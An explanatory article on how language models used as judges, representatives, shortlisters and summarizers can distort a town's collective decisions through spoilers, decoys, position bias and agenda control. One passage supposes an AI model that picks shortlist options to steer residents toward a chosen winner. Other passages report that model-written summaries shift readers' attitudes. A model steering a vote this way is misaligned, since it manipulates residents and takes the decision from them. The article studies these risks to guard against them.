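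Separate scores are also coarse. On a five-point scale, at least two of the town's 12 proposals must tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a model as inconsistent if it gives two answers the same score but prefers one in a direct comparison, or if the comparison contradicts the order of the scores. A town that breaks ties by asking for a direct comparison can expect both kinds of inconsistency.

In a pairwise comparison, a third option can't affect the answer because it isn't in the prompt. But if the answers form a cycle among the top three proposals, like the three voters' preferences among X, Y and Z, a spoiler is unavoidable.

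How often this happens depends on how close the options are. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were inconsistent, and the typical document had none. The inconsistent triples were concentrated in documents whose summaries differed only subtly in quality. When judging fluency, one model had at least one inconsistent triple in two thirds of the documents. A town choosing among several good proposals may therefore get inconsistent comparisons more often than the low average suggests.

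Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied higher-stakes decisions. They had three small language models decide which of two homeless households should get priority for housing, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. In the usual mathematical model of such comparisons, most pairs are far apart in rank and easy to judge, so circular triples become rarer as the list grows. But with the language models, the share of circular triples stayed about the same however many cases there were.

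They also show that a ranking can be free of contradictions within one run and still change in the next. A program that shuffled the households and then answered every question according to that order would never contradict itself, but it would give a new ranking each time. In their tests on four datasets, a Llama model had the fewest circular triples on all four, while a Qwen model was the most stable between runs on all four, despite having the most circular triples on three. A town should check both measures, since a low rate of circular triples doesn't mean that a second run would give the same winner.

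### Order

Adding an option to a list can move the others up or down, so a model that favors certain positions can turn a losing option into a spoiler even if the model ignores the option's content. Position matters much more when the options are closely matched. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offered models pairs of financial options in both orders. When one option was better on both risk and return, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons. When a higher return came with a higher risk, position decided 14% of the choices. When the researchers had set the two options to be about equally attractive, position decided 42%.

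More capable models are less affected by the order of the options on some tests. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the strongest judges' verdicts. But that benchmark has right answers, which a town's close choices probably lack.

Capability seems to help less when the choice is a matter of preference. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products after a sentence or two of context. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the context suggested a treat as when it suggested a practical purchase. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced this effect. The researchers varied the surrounding text rather than the list of options,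 so this is only indirect evidence about spoilers.

People are swayed by presentation too, but often less than models are. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models on shopping choices and found that ratings, prices and persuasive nudges often swayed them three to ten times as much as they swayed people. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game of choosing between baskets of prizes. When the game offered a default basket, four of the models earned exactly the same average, 179.54 points, which suggests that they accepted the default every time. If a town labels one proposal "current plan" before asking a model to choose, the model could favor that proposal in much the same way.

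The standard correction is to repeat the question with the options in different orders and average the results. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) notes that this makes whole-list rankings more stable but needs repeated calls. Averaging can also hide position bias. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out that a model that always recommends the first of two products will look indifferent once the researcher balances the order, because it will choose each product half the time. The town should therefore record how often the answer flips when the order changes, as well as the average. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) similarly conclude that evening out how much each option gains from its position doesn't make a model's rankings trustworthy.

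*One Pass, Any Order* proposes a different design, in which the model can't relate the options' texts to one another and processes each as if it were in the same position. The design is meant to remove order effects, but it should also stop an added option from changing the other options' scores. It might have the same drawback as Jev's yes/no questions, because the model can no longer compare the options.

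Asking several models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If a duplicate option shifts most models' judgments in the same way, a panel of them will agree on the wrong winner.

### Decoys

A decoy, unlike a duplicate, helps the option it resembles. The evidence that decoys work on language models is mixed, partly because the experiments measure different things.

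*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) offers the clearest comparison with people. Liu and He asked people and nine models to rate the credibility of articles about COVID-19 treatments. Some lists included a decoy, an obviously false article placed next to a more subtly false one. GPT-4o rated the subtler article higher on all three topics when the decoy was present. On one topic, for example, the rating was 3.51 out of 5 instead of 3.02. The decoy had no significant overall effect on people's ratings for any topic, although it did affect some subgroups.

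GPT-4o's result depended on how the researchers arranged the prompts. In the version above, the model worked through four searches in one conversation, with its earlier ratings still in the context. When each search had its own prompt, GPT-4o showed the effect on only one topic, and some models rated the subtler article lower when the decoy was there. Starting a fresh conversation for each judgment therefore looks like a simple precaution. One weakness of the study as a test of decoys is that the lists without a decoy had a randomly chosen article in its place, often a credible one. The subtler misinformation may have looked better partly because that article was missing from the lists with the decoy.

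Decoys have also affected choices. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) gave a simulated driver a new toll road that was slower and more expensive than the existing one. The driver rarely took the new road but became more likely to take the existing toll road. The model's written reasoning often began by comparing the two toll roads. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bösch in which decoys shifted the product choices of AI agents that shop through a screen.

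The Jev test found the opposite for similar options, as a label that resembled the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability. Those labels were only similar, whereas the new toll road was worse than the existing one on both time and price. The town's expensive housing scheme with fewer flats is more like the toll road than the labels, so it might well help the original scheme in a model's ranking. A second housing scheme of about the same quality would more likely hurt the original.

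### Copies in the data that train a scoring model

The town could also train a scoring model on residents' own judgments. Developers commonly adapt language models to human preferences this way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People repeatedly pick the better of two answers, and their choices are used to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Developers usually assume that the chance of preferring one answer to another follows Luce's rule, with strengths that depend on the scores.

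A trained reward model scores each answer separately, so adding a new proposal doesn't change the scores of the others. Copies distort the scores earlier, during training. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) explains that the standard training method ranks answers by their average win rate, meaning the share of comparisons each wins, averaged over all the answers in the data. This is close to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on a ballot. If the data contain two copies of an answer, every other answer's record against it counts twice.

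Suppose the town's options are a park, housing and a library, and the 100 residents rank them as follows: 43 park, housing, library; 12 park, library, housing; 25 housing, park, library; and 20 housing, library, park. The park beats both others head-to-head. The library loses to both, but it does slightly better against the park than against housing.

| | Against park | Against housing | Against library | Average with one library | Average with two copies |
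|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | – | 55% | 80% | 67.5% | 71.7% |
| Housing | 45% | – | 88% | 66.5% | 73.7% |

When the data contains one library proposal, the reward model scores the park highest. When the data also contains a second wording of the library proposal, which residents regard as the same thing, the model scores housing highest. The second wording is a spoiler, although no resident has changed their mind and the library is far from winning.

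Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving each answer a lower weight the more it resembles others in the data. If the two library wordings each had half the normal weight, the averages would return to 67.5% and 66.5% and the park would rank first again. The researchers prove that adding a near-copy can't change the learned rewards much under their method. They also tested it on answers to a single prompt, using language models in place of human judges, and extra copies distorted the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one.

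The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly, where "similar" means close by some measure such as embedding distance. This assumption failed for the playground and the dog park. If two texts are close but residents feel very differently about them, the method will reduce the weight of both when it should treat them as separate proposals. This is a smaller mistake than merging them, because both stay in the data with their own scores.

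Reweighting also can't add information that is missing from the comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two people and two answers, no method can always recover the average of the two people's rewards from their choices.

### Models that rank on people's behalf

A model can also fill in the ballots by predicting how each resident would rank the options. The Habermas Machine does this to choose which statements to show people. Other systems let an AI representative take part in the decision itself.

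*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) distinguishes between matching each person's vote and matching the overall vote shares. Finding spoilers requires more than matching the shares of first choices. In the town's original vote, the 27 residents who put park B first had park A second. Suppose a model predicts everyone's first choice correctly but gives those 27 housing as their second. Its first-choice totals would be correct: 28, 27 and 45. But deleting park B from the predicted ballots would make housing win by 72 to 28, when in fact park A would win by 55 to 45. The recount wouldn't show that park B was a spoiler. The paper notes that an error that recurs in every run survives a majority vote, so running the model many times wouldn't help if it made this mistake consistently.

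AI representatives may also make people look more alike than they are. *Habermolt* describes a public platform where each user's agent writes an opinion, can propose statements and ranks everyone's statements, usually without the user present. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more similar (average embedding similarity 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649), though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. If the agents' rankings are as uniform, they will hide disagreements between users, and options that users would rank apart could look like clones.

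Users could correct their agents but rarely did. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform's own system, only eight had ever revised one.

The platform uses the Schulze method, which should protect it from clones, but the way it adds new statements weakens that protection. When an agent proposes a statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking, and the agents may move it later. Suppose the new statement is a near-copy of one that most agents ranked first. The copy lands halfway down their ballots with other statements in between, so the two are not clones in the counted rankings. The insertion can't displace a statement that beats every other one head-to-head unless at least half of the agents had ranked that statement in the lower half of their lists. If the head-to-head results form a cycle, or the leading statement is a compromise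 that many agents only mildly support, the insertion could change the winner. Asking each agent where the new statement belongs before recounting would avoid this, but it would require one more call per agent.

Each agent also normally ranks the whole pool of statements in one prompt, which is the method most sensitive to the order of the options and to which other options are on the list. *Habermolt* doesn't report whether deleting a losing statement and asking the agents to rank the rest again would change the winner.

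In another design, agents negotiate instead of voting. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents had to agree on how to divide a budget among four priorities. Across 5,947 simulated discussions, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if that person's agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative, gave exact figures or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Two people with identical views could therefore have different amounts of influence because their agents differed. This is not a spoiler effect, since the four priorities never changed.

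In a separate experiment with 746 participants, average satisfaction was 6.9 out of 10 when an agent represented them, 6.1 when a single model interviewed them and then wrote the budget, and 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves with four AI agents. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

Anthis and colleagues chose budgets because their first attempt, with written policy statements, produced too little disagreement. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. If simulated voters accept almost any reasonable statement, a simulated election among sixteen such statements would produce mostly near-ties. The order of the list and the presence of other options most influence a model's choice when the options are nearly tied.

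## Cutting a long list to a shortlist

When a town has scores for dozens of proposals, it usually puts only a few to a vote. Whoever chooses those few can decide the result, even if the scores are stable, every resident votes sincerely and the count is fair.

Suppose three proposals remain, the ballot has room for two, and the 100 residents would rank them like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
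|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 32 | C | A | B |

If the assistant drops C, A beats B by 67 to 33. If it drops A, B beats C by 68 to 32. If it drops B, C beats A by 65 to 35. The majorities form a cycle, so the option the assistant drops determines the winner, and each winner would lead by about two to one. Someone who saw only the final vote would think the town had made a clear choice.

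Cutting the list can even produce a winner that everyone likes less than a proposal the assistant dropped. Suppose someone submits D, a more expensive version of B that every resident ranks just below B. If the assistant drops B and shortlists C and D, D wins 68 to 32.

### When one proposal beats all the others

If there is a Condorcet winner, a shortlist that includes it is safe as long as the final vote uses a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. A majority vote between two options is such a rule, but plurality voting isn't, as the town's first vote showed.

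If the shortlist omits the Condorcet winner, no counting rule can elect it, and the ballots won't show the omission. This can easily happen when the shortlist is based on first choices. In the simplified Burlington election, the Democrat is the Condorcet winner but has the fewest first choices, so a top-two shortlist would be the Republican and the Progressive. If each voter could approve two candidates, the Democrat would get 100 approvals, the Progressive 63 and the Republican 37. But a shortlist based on approvals can also omit the Condorcet winner, because approvals don't show which of two approved options a voter prefers.

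### Agenda control

Political scientists have mostly studied agenda control in legislatures and committees, where a chair often has this power. The best-known result is Richard McKelvey's. In the standard setting, each option is a point in a space with at least two dimensions, such as spending on parks and spending on housing. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. The group holds a series of majority votes, and the winner of each faces the next option. Everyone votes sincerely, for the option they prefer in each pair.

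*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) shows that if no option beats all the others (that is, if there is no Condorcet winner), a series of majority votes can lead from any point in the space of options to any other. A chair who knows the voters' preferences can therefore work backwards from the desired outcome to a sequence of votes that produces it. If the options differed on only one dimension, such as total spending, the median voter's ideal point would be a Condorcet winner and the theorem wouldn't apply. With two or more dimensions, a Condorcet winner exists only if the voters' ideal points happen to balance, which is unusual.

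A chair can reach virtually any point even when voters don't judge options by distance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) shows this by assuming only that preferences change smoothly across the space and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The reachable points include some that everyone likes less than some alternative, as with proposal D.

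In practice, a chair probably has less power than this suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that moving a group towards the center of opinion is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end near the center. A Condorcet winner is also more likely when a town has a dozen distinct proposals than when every possible compromise is available. *No Way Out* (2025) notes that, under conditions that arise fairly naturally in politics, a Condorcet winner exists and wins under any agenda.

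A Condorcet winner, a proposal that would beat every other one head to head, protects the group only if it comes up for a vote. An assistant that can drop proposals before the vote can make any proposal win if it beats at least one other, even when majority preferences contain no cycle. It can do this by shortlisting only those two.

Voters can sometimes resist a chair's control of the agenda by voting strategically, for example by rejecting an option they like in an early vote to get a better final result. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, strategic voting reduces a chair's power less than was held in much of the earlier literature, which considered only one type of agenda. The chair's influence grows once the full range of common parliamentary agendas is available, even if everyone votes strategically. Residents who receive a finished shortlist have even fewer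 ways to resist, because they can't vote for a proposal that isn't on it.

The classic experiment began with a real decision, which Plott and Levine (1978) describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*. Their large flying club was about to choose a fleet of aircraft. Members had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred and would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. The agenda divided the options into groups, so each vote kept or eliminated several at once. Plott (1986) recalls in *Dimensions of Parallelism* that the agenda was meant to get the club to pick one member's favorite fleet, and that only that member knew this. The club used the agenda and picked that fleet.

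The club might have chosen the same fleet anyway, so the researchers recreated the decision in a laboratory. They replaced the fleets with letters and paid each participant an amount that depended on which letter the group chose. The payments roughly matched the preferences that club members had reported in a questionnaire after the meeting, with changes that made the group's choice somewhat harder to influence through the agenda. When the researchers changed the agenda and kept the payments the same, the groups' choices changed.

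Plott considers the agenda's influence in the laboratory beyond doubt. One can conclude that it also decided the club's vote only by assuming that members had preferences close to those in the experiment and voted on them in the same way.

### Searching for options that steer a group

A shortlist can also steer a vote through context effects, as the expensive housing scheme did when it made the original look like good value. This is harder to plan because it requires predicting how every combination of options would affect people. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, studied how hard the best combination is to compute. Given a few core options and a pool of extras, they asked which extras to add to make people's choices more alike, make them less alike, or get as many people as possible to prefer a particular core option.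 Deciding which minor proposals to keep alongside two front-runners is the same kind of problem.

The first two goals are NP-hard even when everyone follows Luce's rule, under which extras never change the odds between two other options. Suppose the park is the only core option, with a strength of 2 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, and each extra has the same strength for both of them. With no extras, both always choose the park. With extras whose strengths total 1, Ana chooses it 67% of the time and Ben 33%, a gap of 33 percentage points. With extras totaling 4, the gap shrinks to 22 points, at 33% and 11%. The gap is largest when the total is 1, so dividing Ana and Ben as much as possible requires finding a set of extras whose strengths add up to a target, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

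The third goal is impossible under Luce's rule. Under the three models with context effects that Tomlinson and Benson studied, including elimination by aspects, it is possible but NP-hard in general. Some special cases are easy. If there are two core options and the extras affect everyone in the same way, it is enough to add every extra that helps the target more than its rival.

The general problem is hard to solve, but that offers little protection in practice. Tomlinson and Benson fitted a context-effect model to 97,009 insurance purchases involving 24 types of policy. For each of the 276 pairs, they tried to make the less popular policy the favorite by adding some of the other 22. They checked every combination, about 4.2 million per pair, and found a solution for 252 pairs. A simple search that added whichever policy helped most at each step failed for 37% of those, but the researchers'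 shortcut found nearly all the solutions while checking far fewer combinations. A town with 12 proposals, two of them front-runners, has only 1,024 combinations of the other ten, which a computer could check almost instantly.

These successes are predictions of the fitted model, and no customers saw the altered lists. For a small town, the main obstacle would be predicting residents' reactions accurately enough. An assistant that already predicts how each resident would rank the options has at least a rough version of the model it would need.

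### Four ways to choose a shortlist

A town that wants to limit this power could choose a rule for making the cut in advance. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares four kinds of rule: picking the most popular options, picking those with support across opposing groups, representing groups of voters in proportion to their size, and covering as many different views as possible. All four can work from approvals, where each person marks every option they find acceptable.

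Suppose the town has seven proposals and room for four on the ballot. Four of the proposals are designs for a park, and the others are housing, a library and a car park. Of the 100 residents, 52 approve all four park designs, 33 approve only housing, and 15 approve only the library. Nobody approves the car park.

Picking the most popular proposals fills the ballot with the four park designs. The other 48 residents have nothing on it they approve.

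Justified representation is a minimum standard that prevents this. With *n* voters and *k* places, it requires that in any group of at least *n*/*k* voters who all approve some option in common, at least one member approves something on the shortlist. Here *n*/*k* is 25, so the shortlist needs a park design and housing, but the 15 library supporters are too few to be guaranteed a place. The other two places are unrestricted and could go to the car park and another park design. Hafid and colleagues cite a test by Revel and colleagues in which one or two opinions were typically enough to meet the standard for a list of eight.

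A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns every voter to one option on the shortlist, with equal numbers for each option (here 25). The shortlist fails if some group of 25 or more voters all approve the same option and none of them approves their assigned option. With only one park design on the list, at least 27 park supporters would be assigned to an option they don't approve, so the shortlist would fail. It therefore needs at least two park designs as well as housing. The last place could go to the library.

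A diversity rule picks options that people vote on differently. The distance between two options is the share of residents who approve one but not the other, and the rule keeps every omitted option as close as possible to at least one option on the list. It would pick one park design, housing, the library and the car park. It omits the other park designs because they have the same supporters as the first, but includes the car park even though nobody supports it.

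Cross-group approval, often called bridging, scores each option by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Suppose the town has two districts of 50 residents. A proposal with 45 approvals in the north and 5 in the south scores 10%. One with 20 approvals in each district scores 40% and ranks higher, although fewer residents approve of it overall. This method favors compromises, but the result depends on how residents are grouped, and the town needs to know which group each resident belongs to.

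If the town then holds a plurality vote and park supporters divide evenly among the park designs, the shortlists lead to different results:

| Rule | Shortlist | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular | Four park designs | A park design |
| Balanced justified representation | Two park designs, housing, library | Housing, with 33 votes to 26 for each park design |
| Diversity | One park design, housing, library, car park | The park design, with 52 votes |

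The balanced shortlist represents residents well, but its two park designs split the vote, as park A and park B did. Proportional selection works better for a report on the range of opinion, or for a ballot with a counting rule that limits vote splitting between similar options.

Adding a proposal that doesn't make the shortlist has no effect on a list of the most popular proposals, or on one based on cross-group approval, because each proposal's score depends only on its own approvals. Under a diversity rule, it can change which proposals are shortlisted. Suppose there is one place, and 10, 30 and 50 residents approve proposals 1, 2 and 3, with each larger group containing the smaller ones. The rule picks proposal 2, because its group of approvers differs from each of the other two by only 20 residents. If someone adds a fourth proposal, which has the most support because those 50 residents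 and 40 more approve it, the rule still doesn't pick it but switches to proposal 3, whose group of approvers differs from each of the others by at most 40.

### How the rules compare on real opinions

Hafid and colleagues tested these rules on six questions about protest that samples of the US public had discussed on Remesh, an online deliberation platform. Each question had between 105 and 307 participants and about as many opinions. The researchers counted a participant as unrepresented if they approved none of the selected opinions. A random choice of five opinions left more than 20% of participants unrepresented on two controversial questions and fewer than 5% on the other four.

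On the controversial questions, picking the most popular opinions represented people about as well as picking at random, and sometimes worse, probably because the most popular opinions share many of the same supporters, as the four park designs do. Bridging did better, and the proportional rules did best when the list was very short. With somewhat longer lists, the diversity rule could beat standard and balanced justified representation. The opinions selected by the proportional rules had about as much support across political groups as the most popular opinions did.

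The researchers' own method combines balanced representation with a preference for opinions that differ from those already selected. It usually represented the most people when choosing two or three opinions, and only the diversity rule produced less repetition in small shortlists. However, its way of identifying similar opinions is questionable. In the main tests, it treated two opinions as similar even if up to 80% of participants had voted differently on them, which would include almost any pair. Stricter settings performed worse, but still better than balanced selection alone.

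Remesh participants vote on only a few opinions and a model predicts their other votes, so the researchers repeated the test on 174 five-person groups from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly, where everyone had rated every opinion in their group. The results were similar, except that the most popular opinion did best when the shortlist had only one place. This is a limited check, because a group with five opinions hardly needs a shortlist. Neither test included a vote among the selected opinions, so it's unclear how often the choice of rule would change a group's decision.

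The researchers also gave the job to a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, in a single prompt. It sometimes returned fewer opinions than they asked for, and changing the prompt didn't fix this. A town can avoid the problem by having ordinary software apply the rule, even if a model supplied some of the approvals.

### Proportional slates that a model writes

All of these rules choose from existing options. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposes letting a language model write new statements and using voting theory to decide which ones to include. The aim is a slate, meaning a short list of statements that may contradict one another but together represent the participants. (The Habermas Machine, by contrast, looks for a single statement.)

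Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel with the same main title, limit the slate's total length. If 100 residents share a 100-word slate, each resident in effect controls one word, and a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters. The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes a statement of a given length that as many of the remaining residents as possible would strongly support.
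2. The model predicts how much each of those residents would like it.
3. If enough of them support it to pay for its length, the statement joins the slate, and the procedure removes that number of residents, starting with its strongest supporters.
4. If too few support it, the procedure tries other lengths and then accepts weaker support.

If the model performs both tasks perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation with respect to every possible statement, including ones nobody submitted. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everyone, but they would make the opinions look equally common. The balanced standard requires statements covering the majority's opinion to take up nine tenths of the slate.

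Models make mistakes, and Boehmer and colleagues show how the guarantee weakens as the errors grow. If a model predicts support perfectly but its statements attract only 80% as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group has to be 25% larger to be sure of representation. A 20-word statement would then need 25 supporters rather than 20. The town can run the procedure without knowing how large the errors are, but it would have to estimate them to know how strong its guarantee is.

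In a pilot of the original method with hundreds of participants, the researchers produced five statements on how chatbots should adapt to individual users and judged that these represented the US population's views well. Boehmer and colleagues tested their version with GPT-4o on existing drug reviews and comments from a Pol.is discussion about improving a city. It beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality. The people who wrote the reviews and comments hadn't rated the new statements, so the comparison depends on predictions of what they would have thought.

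The guarantee doesn't cover a later plurality vote among the statements, where two statements for the same large group could split its support.

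## Summarizing the options and the arguments for them

Most residents won't read every proposal and comment, so the town might ask a model to summarize them. A losing option could then become a spoiler by changing how the summary presents the others. For example, the model might cut a sentence about flooding from its description of one option to make room for a third.

### How an extra option could change the text

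Suppose a model has 300 words to summarize the park and the housing scheme, and someone then proposes a car park. If the limit stays the same, each option's share drops from about 150 words to 100. The same cut can hurt one option more than another. The case for housing might fit in one sentence about 40 new homes, while the case for the park depends on explaining both the flood risk and the lack of play areas nearby.

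Adding the car park could also lead the model to compare all the options on income, because the car park would earn parking fees. Housing brings in rent and the park brings in nothing, but a summary of only those two might never have mentioned this difference. The model might also list the options in a different order or group them differently, for example by describing the park and the car park as the two proposals that provide no homes.

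New comments could also change how much coverage each option gets. Suppose 60 residents have written in favor of the park and 40 in favor of housing, and the car park's supporters then send 200 comments. Comments favoring the park fall from 60% of the total to 20%. If the model focuses on common opinions, the park could lose much of its coverage. Housing has less coverage to lose because its supporters were already a minority.

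These are all hypotheses. There is evidence that summaries leave out or distort opinions and that readers respond to them, but the studies below didn't compare summaries of the same options with and without a third option. A town could easily test the first step by having the model write 20 summaries with the car park and 20 without it, then counting how often each argument for the park and for housing appears. Many summaries are needed because the arguments a model includes vary from run to run.

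### Whose opinions a summary represents

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models summarize public opinion. They used ten questions, five with two sides (such as whether the government should accept more refugees) and five open-ended (such as how to improve tipping). For each question, 300 people in the US wrote an opinion. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a question and then rated a summary of the responses to it from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

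The researchers trained a small model on these judgments to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. They then used it to compare 18 language models. Average scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. On the scale people used, this is roughly the difference between 3.4 and 4.0. Summaries scored better as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100.

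To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses to each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Every model represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 (about 0.6 points on the five-point scale) for the question about tariffs and about 0.02 for the question about how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers attribute the larger gap to the smaller number of minority opinions about tariffs.

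They also used software to pick out unusual opinions on all ten original questions. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for people chosen at random. The gap was similar for every model, so switching between these models would not have helped much.

The trained model predicted these gaps, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's ratings. People with unusual opinions might also rate a summary of a large group poorly even when it covers their view, because most of the text is about other opinions. If the model learned this pattern, part of the gap would remain even if the summaries left nothing out.

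The paper is inconsistent about whether the order of the opinions matters. Its introduction reports that summaries are sensitive to order. But in a test described in an appendix, where two models summarized 500 or 1,000 comments, a comment's position in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented the person who wrote it. Shuffling the comments could still change which opinions the summary includes, even if no position has a regular advantage.

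### Changes in tone and emphasis

When models summarize a single document, they sometimes favor its beginning. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had models summarize news interviews and product reviews, then used embeddings to compare each summary with the first, middle and last thirds of the original. They counted a summary as favoring early text if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. This happened in 10.12% of cases, averaged across the models.

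They also had GPT-4o mini label each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 26.42% of cases. In an earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), most changes were to or from neutral, which makes this figure less alarming. For each of the four models in that version, at most 4% of summaries turned a positive text negative or a negative one positive. The most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral. A summary might therefore make an enthusiastic proposal for the park sound flat, which could matter if the summary of the housing scheme kept the original's tone.

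In replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported results for two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B. The label changed in 26.5% to 45.9% of these models' summaries, and 13.0% to 23.7% of the summaries favored early text. These rates are mostly higher than those of the older models, but both newer models are fairly small, and the most capable models might do better.

The reviewers had doubts about both measures. Many texts mix praise and criticism, so giving each a single label oversimplifies them. The 0.05 threshold seemed arbitrary to them, and the measure of emphasis ignores the last third of the text. The area chair also rejected the assumption that every part of an interview matters equally, because if it did, there would be no point in summarizing the interview. A summary may favor the opening because the text puts its main points there.

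If the town pastes all its proposals into one document, a model that favors early text could give more attention to whichever proposal comes first. Adding the car park at the top would then push the park and housing towards the middle. The two studies don't show whether this would happen, because one measured emphasis within a single interview or review and the other looked at long lists of short comments.

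### How summaries affect readers

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether altered summaries change people's choices. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the experiment, in which 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries written by a model. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The 32% increase reported in both the university's article and the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 62%.

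ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a study in which participants chose between two manufacturers of products such as electric kettles. One manufacturer's product had a summary that was more positive than the original review, while the other's review kept its tone. Participants would pay 4.5% more for the product with the positive summary. The researchers deliberately picked summaries that had changed the tone sharply, for example from negative to positive. Only about 2% of review summaries in the earlier version of the study made that particular change, so typical summaries would probably have a much smaller effect.

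This shows that changing one option's description can change which of two options a person prefers, but not how large the effect would be in a vote. The shoppers had little other information, while residents may know the site and discuss the proposals with neighbors. But every resident might read the same summary, so its errors would push many of them in the same direction instead of averaging out. With a lead of 55 to 45, the park would lose if six residents switched, as in the decoy example, but with a lead of 70 to 30 it would lose only if at least 21 switched.

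The experiment also didn't test for spoilers, because the researchers didn't add a third product to see whether it changed the summaries of the first two.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, studied questions closer to a public vote. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Some saw an AI summary that emphasized either benefits or harms, and others saw no summary. Both kinds of summary moved readers' attitudes towards the side the summary emphasized by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Support for related policies fell by 0.23 standard deviations among people who read about harms but did not clearly change among those who read about benefits.

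An effect of 0.23 standard deviations could decide a close vote. Suppose residents' support for a proposal follows a bell curve, and 55% are in favor. If everyone's support fell by that much, about 46% would still be in favor. A 60% majority would shrink to 51%. But these summaries took one side, and the comparison was with no summary. Two reasonably balanced summaries that differ by a sentence or two should differ much less in their effect.

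Familiarity with the issue gave people only partial protection. Summaries of benefits had less effect on the attitudes of people who were more familiar with it, but familiarity made no clear difference to the effect of summaries of harms. Party loyalty may not protect people. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found that people exposed to a politically biased model were more likely to make decisions that matched its bias, even when they supported the other party.

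### Testing summaries with and without the third option

A literature search found no experiment in which researchers varied the list of options and had people vote after reading AI summaries. Two recent studies come fairly close.

In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants voted on three proposals, such as raising the US federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, by rating each one separately on a six-point scale. After voting, they explored other participants' experiences of the issue. To study how people react to losing, the researchers always showed participants a final decision that went against them. Because participants voted first, the experiment can't show whether reading about other people would have changed their votes.

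The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) included a test of the decoy effect. In this study, 3,793 adults in the UK and US worked through four scenarios, each designed to trigger a different bias. Some had no AI advice, some could click to see it, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The AI could reduce people's biases, depending on its design and the type of bias. Participants chose alone, and the AI advised them on the scenario, so the study doesn't show how a decoy would affect a summary that a whole group reads.

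A direct test would need to separate the car park's effect on the summary from its effect on the voters. This would take four sets of participants:

| What the model summarized | Voters who don't know about the car park | Voters who can also choose the car park |
|---|---|---|
| Park and housing only | Read the original text about the park and housing | Read the same text, plus a separate summary of the car park |
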